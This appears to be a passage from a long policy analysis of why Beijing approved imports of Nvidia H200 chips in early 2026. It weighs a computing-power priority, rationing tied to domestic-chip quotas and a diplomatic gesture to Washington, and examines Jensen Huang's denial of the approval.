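Security concerns could instead explain why Beijing chose private companies. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to exclude state bodies, which would have left only private buyers. But security does not explain why the largest private companies came before the small ones, and that part of the choice best supports the view that Beijing put computing power first.

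### Permission for some firms and an unchanged aim

The main objection is that a government can let some companies import chips without changing its long-term aim. Chang herself expected Beijing to keep balancing advanced AI against the switch to Chinese chips. In July 2026, when Beijing was again reportedly about to allow purchases, analysts said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and remained focused on self-sufficiency, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

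Supporters can reply that Beijing had been blocking these same firms two weeks earlier. Neither the companies' needs nor the output of Chinese factories changed much in that time, so something must have changed in Beijing. Officials did change a decision, but they may have done so without changing their priorities. The block could have been a pause while they settled the terms.

The argument is also in tension with its own premise that Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand. If they could already sell everything they made, imported H200s would take few sales from them. Analysts quoted by Cao in *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei* in effect made this point when they said that Chinese demand left room for both American and domestic chips. In that case, Beijing gave up little self-reliance by approving the purchases, so the approval is weak evidence that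 it valued computing power more than self-reliance.

The best answer to this is that training their next models on H200s would give ByteDance and Alibaba less reason to move away from Nvidia's software, even if Chinese chipmakers sold every chip they made. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own tools, and moving their work to Huawei's equivalent takes time and money. Wang and Delach found this worry in People's Daily and in the business press. So the approval probably did set back self-reliance, though by less than the headline number of chips suggests.

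### What the view predicts

If Beijing put computing power first, it would want the chips running quickly. One would then expect the three firms to have placed orders promptly after approval, the companies waiting in the queue to have received approvals too, and officials to have loosened any terms that slowed purchases.

On the day of the report, Reuters' fifth source had already cast doubt on whether orders would come promptly. A short delay would be weak evidence against this view. Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times, and no sensible company would pay billions of dollars before knowing the final conditions. A delay of several months would be harder to reconcile with an urgent need for chips, unless Washington was responsible. MERICS noted that US security reviews had reportedly held up exports.

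Further approvals are a better test of this view because they depended on Beijing alone. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026), officials were reportedly preparing in July to let Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and other leading companies buy H200s. The expected total was fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half the January figure.

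## The view that Beijing made a rationed exception and kept its aim

A plan for fewer than 200,000 chips looks more like rationing than a rush for computing power. On this view, self-reliance remained Beijing's policy and the H200 was a stopgap. Officials let a few leading developers buy enough chips to keep training competitive models, attached conditions that sent some of their money to Chinese chipmakers, and left other companies to buy Chinese chips.

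In early January, before the approval, sources told The Information that officials saw American chips as a stopgap while Chinese manufacturers caught up, according to The Decoder. Domino Theory's *Nvidia's H200 is headed to Chinese military firms* later described the approval of some orders as a "middle road" that would partly satisfy the big technology companies.

### Support for Chinese chipmakers and distrust of Washington

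In December 2025, while officials were asking companies how many H200s they needed, China was weighing incentives of up to $70 billion for its chip industry, according to a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. That is about six and a half times the value of the January order at Nvidia's reported price. The comparison is rough, because officials had not adopted the package and it might have covered several years, but it suggests they expected domestic chipmakers to supply the country in the long run. By May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, was pursuing a supply-chain security review aimed at reducing dependence on American chips, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

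Beijing also had a practical reason to limit its purchases. Washington had cut off the H20 in April 2025 and could do the same with the H200. Wang and Delach cite a December 2025 commentary in Economic Daily, a Chinese newspaper, which argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged. Shah, an analyst quoted in The Nightly's *Nvidia can sell the more advanced H200 AI chip to China*, called dependence on Nvidia a "liability" and thought self-sufficiency was Beijing's only viable long-term strategy.

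A government can hold these opinions and still import chips. An H200 already in a Chinese data centre keeps working if Washington later stops sales, so it makes sense to buy some while they are available, as long as companies do not come to rely on further deliveries. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China based its development "on its own strengths" but was willing to cooperate. This also fits the view, although Quartz reasonably called the language boilerplate.

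### Analysts' accounts of the July plan

Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post in July 2026 made the case most directly. They called the new purchase plan a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the training bottleneck and give Chinese chipmakers time to develop better products, Feng reports. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, said Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

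Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) described a "just enough" policy that let Chinese laboratories continue training models but capped imports so that Nvidia would not crowd out Chinese efforts to make training chips. It thought Beijing was conceding little, but would not treat the plan as settled until money and chips changed hands. Liu, in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*, wrote that Beijing had been reluctant because it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, and that it made the new plan because soaring demand had caused a shortage. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, also wrote that access was limited and that the campaign for self-reliance remained in place.

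These accounts are persuasive about July but less so about January. The January total was more than twice July's and roughly equalled what Alibaba and ByteDance had separately told Nvidia they wanted. Tencent's needs came on top of that, but approving most of what the biggest buyers asked for is not very tight rationing. If January was a rationed exception, Beijing rationed mainly by restricting who could buy and on what terms.

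### Two ministries approved and the NDRC set the terms

On 30 January, Reuters reported that China had also approved H200 purchases by the start-up DeepSeek. In the version published by The Standard, two people said the industry and commerce ministries had granted approvals to DeepSeek and the three other firms, subject to conditions that officials were still finalising. One of them said the NDRC was deciding those conditions.

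An approval without final terms is of limited use to a buyer. ByteDance could not work out the full cost of an H200 until it knew how many Chinese chips it would also have to buy. The NDRC, which had reportedly asked companies in the summer of 2025 to avoid all Nvidia chips, could therefore delay or shrink purchases that two ministries had already accepted. Its control of the terms is among the better evidence that self-reliance still guided policy, though the claim that it had this control in January depends on one anonymous person.

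Later reporting supports this view. In August the Financial Times reported that the NDRC had to approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Either the agency had gained power since January, or Reuters' sources had described only part of its role.

Officials also seem to have handled each company separately, consistent with the Financial Times's December report. Wccftech, summarising The Information, said officials would approve a purchase only if the same work could not run on Chinese chips. In January other companies were queuing for approval, and DeepSeek's approval became public two days after those of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Reuters gave only a combined total for the three firms, so the January reports do not show how officials divided the chips among them.

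DeepSeek's inclusion fits a policy of supplying the leading model developers, because the company is much smaller than the three firms and matters mainly for its models. But Beijing may have conceded little by approving it, since DeepSeek would still have needed a US licence and Washington had obvious grounds to refuse one. The US rule barred military users, and a senior American lawmaker had just alleged that Nvidia helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used.

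In December, officials considered capping each company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to its existing and planned purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. They also considered barring the H200 from sensitive sectors such as finance and energy, and Bloomberg later reported plans to exclude state bodies. Regulators would communicate such limits through "window guidance", informal instructions not backed by a published rule, which suits a temporary exception.

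### The domestic-chip quota

Of the conditions, the domestic-chip quota bears most directly on self-reliance. Two sources told Reuters that a proposal was made at the emergency meetings of 10 December to bundle every H200 with a certain ratio of Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*. RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* cites a 7 January report by The Information that Beijing was expected to make purchases of Chinese AI chips mandatory.

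Bloomberg's 23 January story, in Advisor Perspectives, was vaguer. It reported that Beijing would "encourage" the purchases but had set no exact number, so it is hard to tell how much choice the companies had.

MLex, a news service that specialises in regulation, reported on 29 January in *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the first companies to gain approval under a mandate that fixed the ratio of Nvidia's products to Chinese chips at 70:30. It put the approved purchases at several hundred thousand H200s, which agrees with Reuters.

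The reports are compatible if the NDRC chose the ratio between 23 and 29 January and left other terms open. But Reuters' sources still described the conditions as unfinished on 30 January, so MLex may have learned of a draft. Four news organisations reported some form of quota plan, so its existence is well supported. The 70:30 ratio is less certain because only MLex reported it.

The order of the words in MLex's report implies 70% Nvidia and 30% Chinese. Counted in units, with 400,000 H200s making up 70% of the total, the three firms would have had to buy:

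400,000 × 30/70 ≈ 171,000 Chinese chips

If the ratio ran the other way, with 30% Nvidia and 70% Chinese, the requirement would have been more than five times as large:

400,000 × 70/30 ≈ 933,000 Chinese chips

Officials could also have measured the purchases by spending or computing power. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the H200s would cost $10.8 billion, and the same fractions give the spending on Chinese chips. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital Partners estimated in December that an H200 had about two to three times the performance of the most advanced Chinese chips. By that estimate, a buyer would need two or three Chinese chips to match each H200.

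| What officials count | 70% Nvidia, 30% Chinese | 30% Nvidia, 70% Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 171,000 chips | 933,000 chips |
| Money | $4.6 billion | $25.2 billion |
| Computing power | 343,000 to 514,000 chips | 1.9 million to 2.8 million chips |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, and called its assumptions "very aggressive". The mildest version of the quota would take less than a tenth of that output. If the 70% instead referred to domestic chips and was counted by computing power, the three companies would need nearly all of that output or more. Such a quota would hardly have been workable, which is another reason to think that the 70% referred to Nvidia.

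Each way of counting would also encourage different behaviour. A quota in units lets a company buy the cheapest Chinese chips it can find, however weak. A quota in money gives it much less reason to bargain, because it has to spend the sum anyway, so Chinese chipmakers could charge more. A money quota would also grow with the price of the H200. If Nvidia passed on the whole American tariff, the three firms' bill would rise to $13.5 billion, and their required spending on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers would rise from $4.6 billion to $5.8 billion.

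A quota based on computing power would burden companies that bought weak chips the most and favor the best Chinese chip designers. The burden would also shrink as Chinese chips improved. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that by June 2026 industry analysts considered Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. If a Chinese chip fully matched the H200, the requirement at a 70:30 ratio would fall to 171,000 chips, the same as under a quota based on the number of chips.

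The burden would also depend on which purchases counted. The December proposal for a cap included existing and planned purchases of Chinese chips. Under such a rule, a company that already intended to buy enough of them would not have had to change its plans. Alibaba designs its own AI processors and could have used them to meet part of its quota if they qualified.

A 70:30 ratio is rather mild for a policy of self-reliance. TrendForce had expected Chinese chips to take half of the home market in 2026, so the three firms could have met the quota while relying on Nvidia more than the average Chinese buyer. The quota would have kept them as customers of Chinese chipmakers without pushing them to switch away from Nvidia. This is consistent with a stopgap, but also with a government that put computing power first and offered its chipmakers some compensation.

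### How rationing could help Chinese chipmakers

Training a large model takes many powerful chips working together, often for weeks. Answering users' queries, known as inference, is easier to divide among weaker chips. The Decoder reported that companies such as Huawei could make chips for inference but lacked the technology to train large models. If so, Huawei loses few sales when a Chinese laboratory trains on H200s, as long as the laboratory still uses Chinese chips for inference.

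Tom's Hardware's *Beijing tells companies to pause H200 purchases* suggested in January that companies could divide the work by using the quota chips for inference. According to Trivium China, the plan reported in July went further and reserved the H200s for training, so Chinese chipmakers would keep the inference market.

Companies outside the ration would buy Chinese chips for training as well. A small developer that cannot get H200s has to adapt its software to Huawei's tools, and after doing that work it has less reason to return to Nvidia. It also gives Huawei revenue and reports of faults. Wang and Delach found this argument in Chinese policy commentary, which held that the H200 became available just when domestic chips needed a large market and experience in use.

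Even the confusion over approvals may have served Beijing's aim. MERICS observed that the general uncertainty was benefiting Chinese chipmakers, presumably because a company that has to open a data centre on schedule cannot rely on chips that customs may stop. The uncertainty would have affected the three firms too, since they had approvals but no final terms.

The market moved in the direction Beijing wanted. Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. It predicted that in 2026 Nvidia's share would fall to around 8% and Huawei's would grow to about 50%, the Associated Press reported. But American export controls had kept Nvidia's better chips out for years, so Chinese rationing can explain only part of the change.

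### How rationing could fail

Companies could respond by not ordering, which Reuters' fifth source said was already happening in January. If China set the restrictive terms, they were defeating part of their purpose, because a quota tied to H200 purchases produces no extra sales for Huawei when nobody buys an H200. The delay would still do Chinese chipmakers little harm, since companies that need computing power and have no H200s must buy something else. It would hurt the leading laboratories that the exception is supposed to help.

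Companies could also buy Chinese chips to satisfy the quota and leave them unused. Chinese chipmakers would get the money but learn nothing about how their products perform, so the quota would work as a tax on Nvidia purchases. The risk was greater if officials counted units, because a company could then meet the quota with cheap chips. The practice seems unlikely to have become widespread in 2026, though. Alibaba said in May that it had no idle processors, and a company with customers waiting for computing power has good reason to use every chip it owns.

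Supply was the more serious obstacle. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). When Chinese chips are that scarce, a strict quota limits H200 imports to the number that Chinese factories can match with their own chips. It also makes the three firms compete for Chinese chips with the small companies that were supposed to become Huawei's customers. ByteDance can pay more and order earlier than a start-up can, so a quota on ByteDance might leave the start-up with neither kind of chip.

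Companies must justify each purchase, so if officials approve H200s only for work that Chinese chips cannot do, a company that moves its training to Huawei's chips weakens its case for the next batch. Its engineers then have a reason to try less hard, or at least to keep quiet about good results. A quota avoids this problem because it rewards a company for buying Chinese chips whether or not they match Nvidia's.

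Some buyers could also bypass the rationing system. After customs blocked the H200 in January, Chinese companies considered buying it on the black market because of "urgent need", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. A smuggled chip is subject to no quota or limits on use, and its owner still depends on Nvidia's software. Tight rationing makes such purchases more attractive, unless the authorities also act against smuggling.

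### Expected volumes and timing

If Beijing made a rationed exception for the H200, imports should have stayed small compared with demand, and the NDRC should have released the chips gradually, one company at a time. The reports from July and August broadly fit this view. The planned total fell to fewer than 200,000 chips, and ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 each. American licensing could also have kept deliveries low, so these numbers are weaker evidence than the case-by-case approvals, a procedure Beijing chose itself.

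On this view, Beijing should also have tightened the ration as Chinese supply grew, unless demand grew faster. In June 2026 He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency", yet within two weeks officials were reportedly preparing to let more H200s in. According to Liu, the July plan came after demand had soared and left a shortage, so Beijing could have been confident in Huawei's progress and still short of chips that year.

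The July plan does not favour either view by itself, because a government that put computing power first would also have loosened its rules during a shortage. But the plan's size supports the view that Beijing was rationing imports. Trivium China expected Chinese laboratories to still have far less computing power than their leading American rivals after the purchases, and a government that put closing that gap first would have had little reason to cap imports at less than half of what the companies had requested.

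## The view that the approval was a gesture to Washington

Other observers saw a diplomatic motive for the approval. On the day of the Reuters report, Semafor wrote that the approval pointed to a "nascent US-China rapprochement" before a visit to Beijing that Trump was planning for April. On this view, Beijing let the three firms buy H200s partly because the Trump administration wanted to sell them, and Beijing hoped for goodwill or something more concrete in return.

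### What Washington stood to gain

The H200 was linked to the trade truce from the start. In 2025 China pushed Trump into cutting tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many factories need, according to *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*, a December Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea that October, and US officials said the two would meet four times in 2026. Trump cleared the H200 about five weeks after the truce.

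The best argument for the diplomatic view is that Chinese purchases would have helped Trump while requiring little sacrifice from Beijing. They would have brought the US government up to $2.7 billion from the January order and answered critics who pointed out that China did not seem to want the chips. Chinese companies were asking for H200s anyway.

Analysts had already described the chips as a bargaining tool, but to explain why Beijing had blocked them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Reuters in mid-January that Beijing "believes the US is desperate to sell AI chips to China", so it could extract concessions in return for approval. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group thought Beijing was seeing what "bigger concessions" it could get on American technology controls. GDN Online carried both comments. Wu Xinbo, who has advised the Chinese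 Foreign Ministry, expected China to use its leverage over rare earths and farm purchases to seek concessions on Taiwan during Trump's visit.

If McGuire and Goujon were right about the block, the approval is puzzling, because Beijing would have given up its leverage before the negotiation. It approved the purchases about two weeks after the block, well before Trump was due, and Reuters' account in LexisNexis, *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*, mentions no American concession in between. Reuters attributed the approval to the needs of Chinese internet companies.

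It is also unclear which side was doing the other a favour. Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggested that Trump's decision to allow the sales might be a goodwill gesture towards China, according to The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides of China-US* (2026), a South China Morning Post story. Many Chinese commentators saw the decision as a trap to keep China dependent on American technology. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said that lifting the ban did not mean "a de-escalation in the tech competition". If Beijing shared any of these views, it might still have approved the purchases, but it would have had less reason to see the approval as a gesture to Washington.

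### What Chinese officials said

No Chinese official publicly described the approval as a gesture. On 29 January, AFP asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun to confirm the approval and explain what it signalled for relations with the United States. Guo replied that the ministry had responded "on multiple occasions" and referred the reporter to "competent authorities", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026* (2026). Wang and Delach report that earlier that month another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had described American chip restrictions as part of a coercive technology policy.

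Although Beijing did not announce the approval, it could have told American diplomats privately or expected Nvidia to pass on the news. Huang had already said in early January that he was "not expecting any press releases", according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*. But a gesture works only if the other side notices it and knows that it was meant as one. The approval was unpublished, its terms were unfinished, and Beijing's own spokesperson would not confirm it, so it was a poor way of getting Trump's attention.

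The chips do not seem to have featured much in the trade talks that followed either. In March the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in Paris to prepare for the leaders' summit. They discussed farm goods, critical minerals and new bodies to manage trade and investment, and the American side pressed China to buy Boeing aircraft and US energy, according to Lawder (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China discuss farm goods, managed trade in ‘remarkably stable’ Paris talks-sources*. Lawder's two sources described other possible purchases in some detail but did not mention the H200, though it may still have come up.

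### Huang's week in China

The timing seemed to support the diplomatic view, because Reuters reported that Beijing granted the approval during Huang's visit to China. Huang arrived in Shanghai on Friday 23 January and inspected Nvidia's new office, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang visits China, inspects new Shanghai office* (2026). He was due at a company party on the Saturday. He reached Beijing on Sunday 25 January, went on to Shenzhen, and flew to Taipei on Thursday 29 January.

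The stated purpose of Huang's visit to Shanghai was to celebrate the new year with staff. *Nvidia CEO visiting Shanghai as US eases curbs on H200 chips* (Ma, 2026) reported that he would also meet important Chinese customers, according to sources who spoke to the state newspaper China Daily. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explores Shanghai wet market* also mentioned events for suppliers, and cited sources who believed that he had really come to resolve the chip sales issue.

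Huang had made much the same trip in each of the two previous years. Fortune (2024) reported that he visited the offices in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing in January 2024. He returned to the same three cities in January 2025, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO celebrates Lunar New Year with employees in Beijing, Shenzhen* (2025). So the approval does not explain why he was in China that week. Still, he very likely used the trip to lobby for the H200.

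Business Recorder's *Nvidia’s CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026) paraphrases Huang as telling reporters in Taipei that he had visited "customers, partners and government officials". Neither that report nor the accounts of the trip by TechNode and China Daily name the officials or their agencies. The officials could have been ministers with a say over imports, or city officials welcoming a large employer.

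Huang's July 2025 visit was much more public. *黄仁勋对H200中国订单获批表示乐观* (德正, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW, recalls press reports from that time that he had met the commerce minister, Wang Wentao. A second meeting with Wang in January would have mattered because the commerce ministry was one of the two ministries that reportedly granted the approvals. There is no public sign that one took place.

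### Whether the visit brought about the approval

The visit could have caused the approval, if officials would otherwise have refused it or taken longer. Officials could also have already decided to approve the purchases and used the visit as a convenient occasion to act. Or both events could have fallen in late January by coincidence.

The order of events suggests that Huang's visit was not the main cause. Bloomberg reported the approval in principle on the day he landed, and described it as recent. The story was out before US markets opened that Friday, since Invezz's *Is Nvidia's China curse about to be lifted?* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose more than 2% in early trading. Huang reached Beijing two days later, so nothing he said to officials there could have produced a decision that regulators had already passed on to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

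Jensen Huang might have sped up the final step of the approval. Officials could also have acted in anticipation of his visit, since Bloomberg had already reported his travel plans, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to visit China*. But within weeks of his July 2025 visit, officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

A rough calculation shows how surprising a coincidence would be. On 8 January Bloomberg reported that China planned to approve some purchases by the end of March, which left 83 days. Huang was in China for about seven of them. If every day was equally likely, the chance that the approval would fall during his visit was:

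7 ÷ 83 ≈ 8%

That looks suspicious, but the days were not equally likely. By 23 January the three firms could already prepare orders, and Nvidia hoped to deliver the first chips by mid-February. Suppose officials wanted to finish before the Lunar New Year on 17 February. They then had 25 days from Huang's arrival, and the chance becomes:

7 ÷ 25 = 28%

A coincidence that small needs no special explanation. The holiday may account for both events, since Huang makes his annual trip for it and it is a natural deadline for Chinese officials and companies.

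Better evidence could show whether Huang's visit caused the approval, gave officials a convenient occasion for it, or only coincided with it. If the visit was the cause, someone who attended a meeting might describe officials changing their minds, or the terms might differ before and after it. If it was a convenient occasion, records might show that officials held back finished approvals until Huang arrived, or that an official told him the good news in person. If the timing was a coincidence, the ministries would have processed the applications at their usual pace and granted more approvals after he left.

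The available evidence fits poorly with the idea that officials timed the approval for Huang's visit. Huang said in Taipei that Beijing still had to decide, so if officials had timed it for his benefit, either they had not told him or he was pretending not to know. Coincidence is the simplest explanation, though the visit may have had a small influence. Even if officials did time the approval for Huang, they were pleasing a company that wanted to sell chips, which is not quite the same as making a gesture to the US government.

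### The Beijing summit in May

Trump's visit, originally planned for April, took place from 13 to 15 May and should have been a natural moment for Beijing to use the H200 as a gesture. The White House had left Huang off its first list of 16 business leaders, but he boarded the president's plane when it refuelled in Alaska. Nvidia sources told the Chinese press that the company had arranged the invitation two days earlier, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), so it may have been less sudden than it looked. The Next Web reported that Huang wanted Beijing to allow H200 deliveries and ease its export restrictions on rare-earth magnets and gallium, a metal used in chips. By then, Washington had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies.

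Accounts conflict on what the leaders said about chips. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). He called buying H200s "a sovereign decision for China", according to a New York Times report carried in World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Trump first told reporters that the subject "didn't come up" and that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". He then said that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that".

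Huang told Bloomberg Television that he had not discussed the H200 directly with Xi or the premier, Li Qiang, but that Trump "had some conversations with the leaders", according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss expects Chinese market to re-open ‘over time’* (2026).

Greer and Trump may both have been right, since Greer was talking about American export controls and Trump about Chinese purchases. Bloomberg also published Greer's remarks shortly after 8 a.m. Beijing time on 15 May, before or at about the same time as a small meeting between Trump and Xi that morning. Trump and Xi most likely discussed the H200 briefly and agreed nothing. Neither government's official summary mentioned technology competition, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

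The approval did not immediately lead to deliveries. A week after the summit, Nvidia was still unsure whether it would sell any H200s in China, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026). Asia Times reported that the company shipped none there in the first half of 2026.

Trump's visit to Beijing weakens the view that the January approval was a gesture. Nvidia's chief executive was in his delegation and the American licences were ready, so Xi could have pleased Trump by letting a few thousand chips through customs. Xi instead made other concessions, including a pledge to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and more American farm goods. Beijing was evidently willing to please Trump by buying American goods, but not by letting in the chips.

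Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that Beijing no longer saw easing American chip controls as a top priority, because the controls forced Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. Fudan's account gave another reason for reluctance, which was that by accepting the 25% payment and compulsory testing in the United States, Beijing could seem to recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. That would have made an approval a bigger concession than it first appears, and so a more meaningful gesture, but it also makes it less likely that Beijing meant the approval as a gesture.

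### A gesture held back for a better price

Defenders of the diplomatic view can reply that a gesture need not be permanent. Beijing may have approved the purchases in January to improve the mood, then held the chips back when Washington offered too little in return. An approval without final terms suits this purpose because officials can delay it without formally breaking a promise. The Next Web reported before the summit that China was expected to ask for looser American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which would have mattered far more to it than a batch of H200s. If Trump refused, Xi had a reason to save the H200 purchases for later negotiations.

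Events in July lend this view some support. Asia Times described the new plan to import up to 200,000 H200s as one of several "olive branches" before Xi's expected visit to the United States around 24 September. That month China also released a detained pastor at Trump's request and bought 472,000 tonnes of American soybeans in a single sale.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Trump and Xi had four meetings planned for 2026, so an approval in almost any month would have come shortly before one of them. The July plan also followed an American restriction rather than a concession. On 31 May the US Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips bound for the overseas units of Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of abusing export controls, according to Beijing Review's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts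 global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Chinese companies that could no longer get chips so easily in Singapore or Malaysia needed more of them at home, which would explain the plan even if it was not a gesture.

The reply also makes the view very hard to disprove, because any decision fits if an approval counts as a gesture and a delay counts as bargaining. To test the view, one would need to know what Beijing asked for in exchange for the H200, and whether it released more chips when Washington gave way. No source has described such a demand in connection with the January approval. Without evidence of one, diplomacy may help to explain when Beijing acted, but it explains little about why officials chose those three buyers or tied their purchases to Chinese chips, since neither choice would have mattered much to Trump.

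## Whether Beijing had approved the purchases by 28 January

All three views of Beijing's motives assume that it had approved the purchases, but Jensen Huang disputed that. On 29 January, a day after the Reuters report, he told reporters in Taipei that Beijing was still deciding and that Nvidia had received no orders. His account and that of the anonymous sources conflict less than they first seem to, because "approval" could mean several different steps.

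### The reports of an approval

Like Reuters, The Wall Street Journal and MLex reported an approval. Citing people familiar with the matter, the Journal wrote on 28 January that Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance had permission to receive a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, and that it expected more approvals within weeks, according to *Nvidia boss hopeful of China allowing chip sales* (2026), an AFP story on Space Daily. MLex published its own report of "initial approvals" the next day, about two hours after Huang landed in Taipei.

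The three reports agree that Beijing had approved purchases and roughly how large the approval was, but the details are less certain. Only Reuters gave the figure of more than 400,000. MLex and AFP's summary of the Journal story named Alibaba and ByteDance as examples but did not mention Tencent, although Bloomberg had listed Tencent among the companies earlier allowed to prepare orders.

Reuters updated its story on 28 January, citing two sources for the approval in the version carried by Business Recorder, *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200 AI* (2026), and four in the later version carried by The Standard. The later sources added the companies' names and a total without contradicting the first two, which makes the report slightly more credible. But the four may not be independent, since they could all be employees who heard about the same call from a ministry.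 Reuters did not indicate whether its sources worked for the buyers, the government or Nvidia, and some of them may also have spoken to the Journal.

### What Huang said in Taipei

The strongest version of Huang's denial appears in *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026), published by Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency. He said of Beijing, "They are still deciding, and we are waiting patiently." He called the Reuters report "fake news" and questioned the purpose of such misinformation, saying Nvidia had not received any formal purchase orders.

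Two other accounts support this in substance. Citing the Taiwanese outlet UDN, Gairola (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Memory Needs Are Rising During Taiwan* that Huang dismissed rumours in mainland China of an approval. The Taiwanese technology site mashdigi updated *China has finally released the first batch of hundreds of thousands* to say that Huang considered the reports untrue. Neither account contains the phrase "fake news", which may be the agency's translation if Huang was speaking Chinese, but it is fairly clear that he rejected the reports.

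The international agencies made Huang sound much milder. Reuters, in Business Recorder, and AFP both quoted him as hoping for a favourable decision, and neither mentioned that he had rejected the reports. This was awkward for Reuters, because he had dismissed its own story. The next day, its report in The Standard, *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*, acknowledged only that Nvidia "had not received such information". AFP had less at stake and also left out the rejection, so the agencies may simply have picked different quotations.

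According to SemiWiki's *I’m hoping that the Chinese government would allow Nvidia to sell the*, Bloomberg also quoted Huang as saying that Beijing was still deciding, and reported that customers had placed no new H200 orders during his trip. By contrast, the Chinese-language DW article by 德正 began by reporting that Huang had said Beijing would allow the sales, but later quoted him as saying only that he hoped it would.

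### Whose licence was "being finalised"

Huang also told reporters that "the actual license for H200 is being finalised". Reuters, in its headline, took this to mean China's permission, while FX Leaders took it to mean the American export licence in *Nvidia Confirms No Final Nod for H200 in China Yet*. DW's Chinese translation does not specify whose licence he meant either.

His next sentence supports the American reading. According to Reuters, he continued, "I'm hoping that also the Chinese government would allow Nvidia to sell" the chip. The word "also" suggests that he had just been talking about someone else's permission. AFP replaced "also" with an ellipsis, and the DW translation dropped it.

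Nvidia was still negotiating with Washington. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described the US government on 6 January as "working feverishly" on the applications. On 4 February, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that Washington had indicated about two weeks earlier that it would license sales to ByteDance. Nvidia had not accepted the terms, including the know-your-customer requirement as drafted. The American reading is therefore more likely, although there is some evidence for the Chinese one. Focus Taiwan paraphrases Huang as saying that the United States had already cleared the H200 for sale, but he could have been referring to the rule of 13 January, which made licences possible but did not grant any.

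That makes Huang's statement harder to reconcile with Reuters' report. If he meant the Chinese licence, he nearly confirmed the report, because Reuters' sources also said Beijing was settling the final terms. If he meant the American licence, his only statement about Beijing was that it had not yet decided.

### Huang's purchase-order test

Huang said at the CES trade show on 6 January that he expected no announcement from Beijing. He suggested that purchase orders would indicate approval: "If the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders," according to The Standard.

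The January approval failed this test. Huang had no orders on 29 January, and Reuters' fifth source agreed that customers were not yet placing them. Huang cited the lack of orders as a reason to reject the report, but it is weaker evidence against approval than an order would be for it. A company might have Beijing's approval but dislike the terms, as the fifth source described, or it might be waiting for Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H200 demand in China is 'very high' as export licenses* had reported in January that shipments depended on final US approvals.

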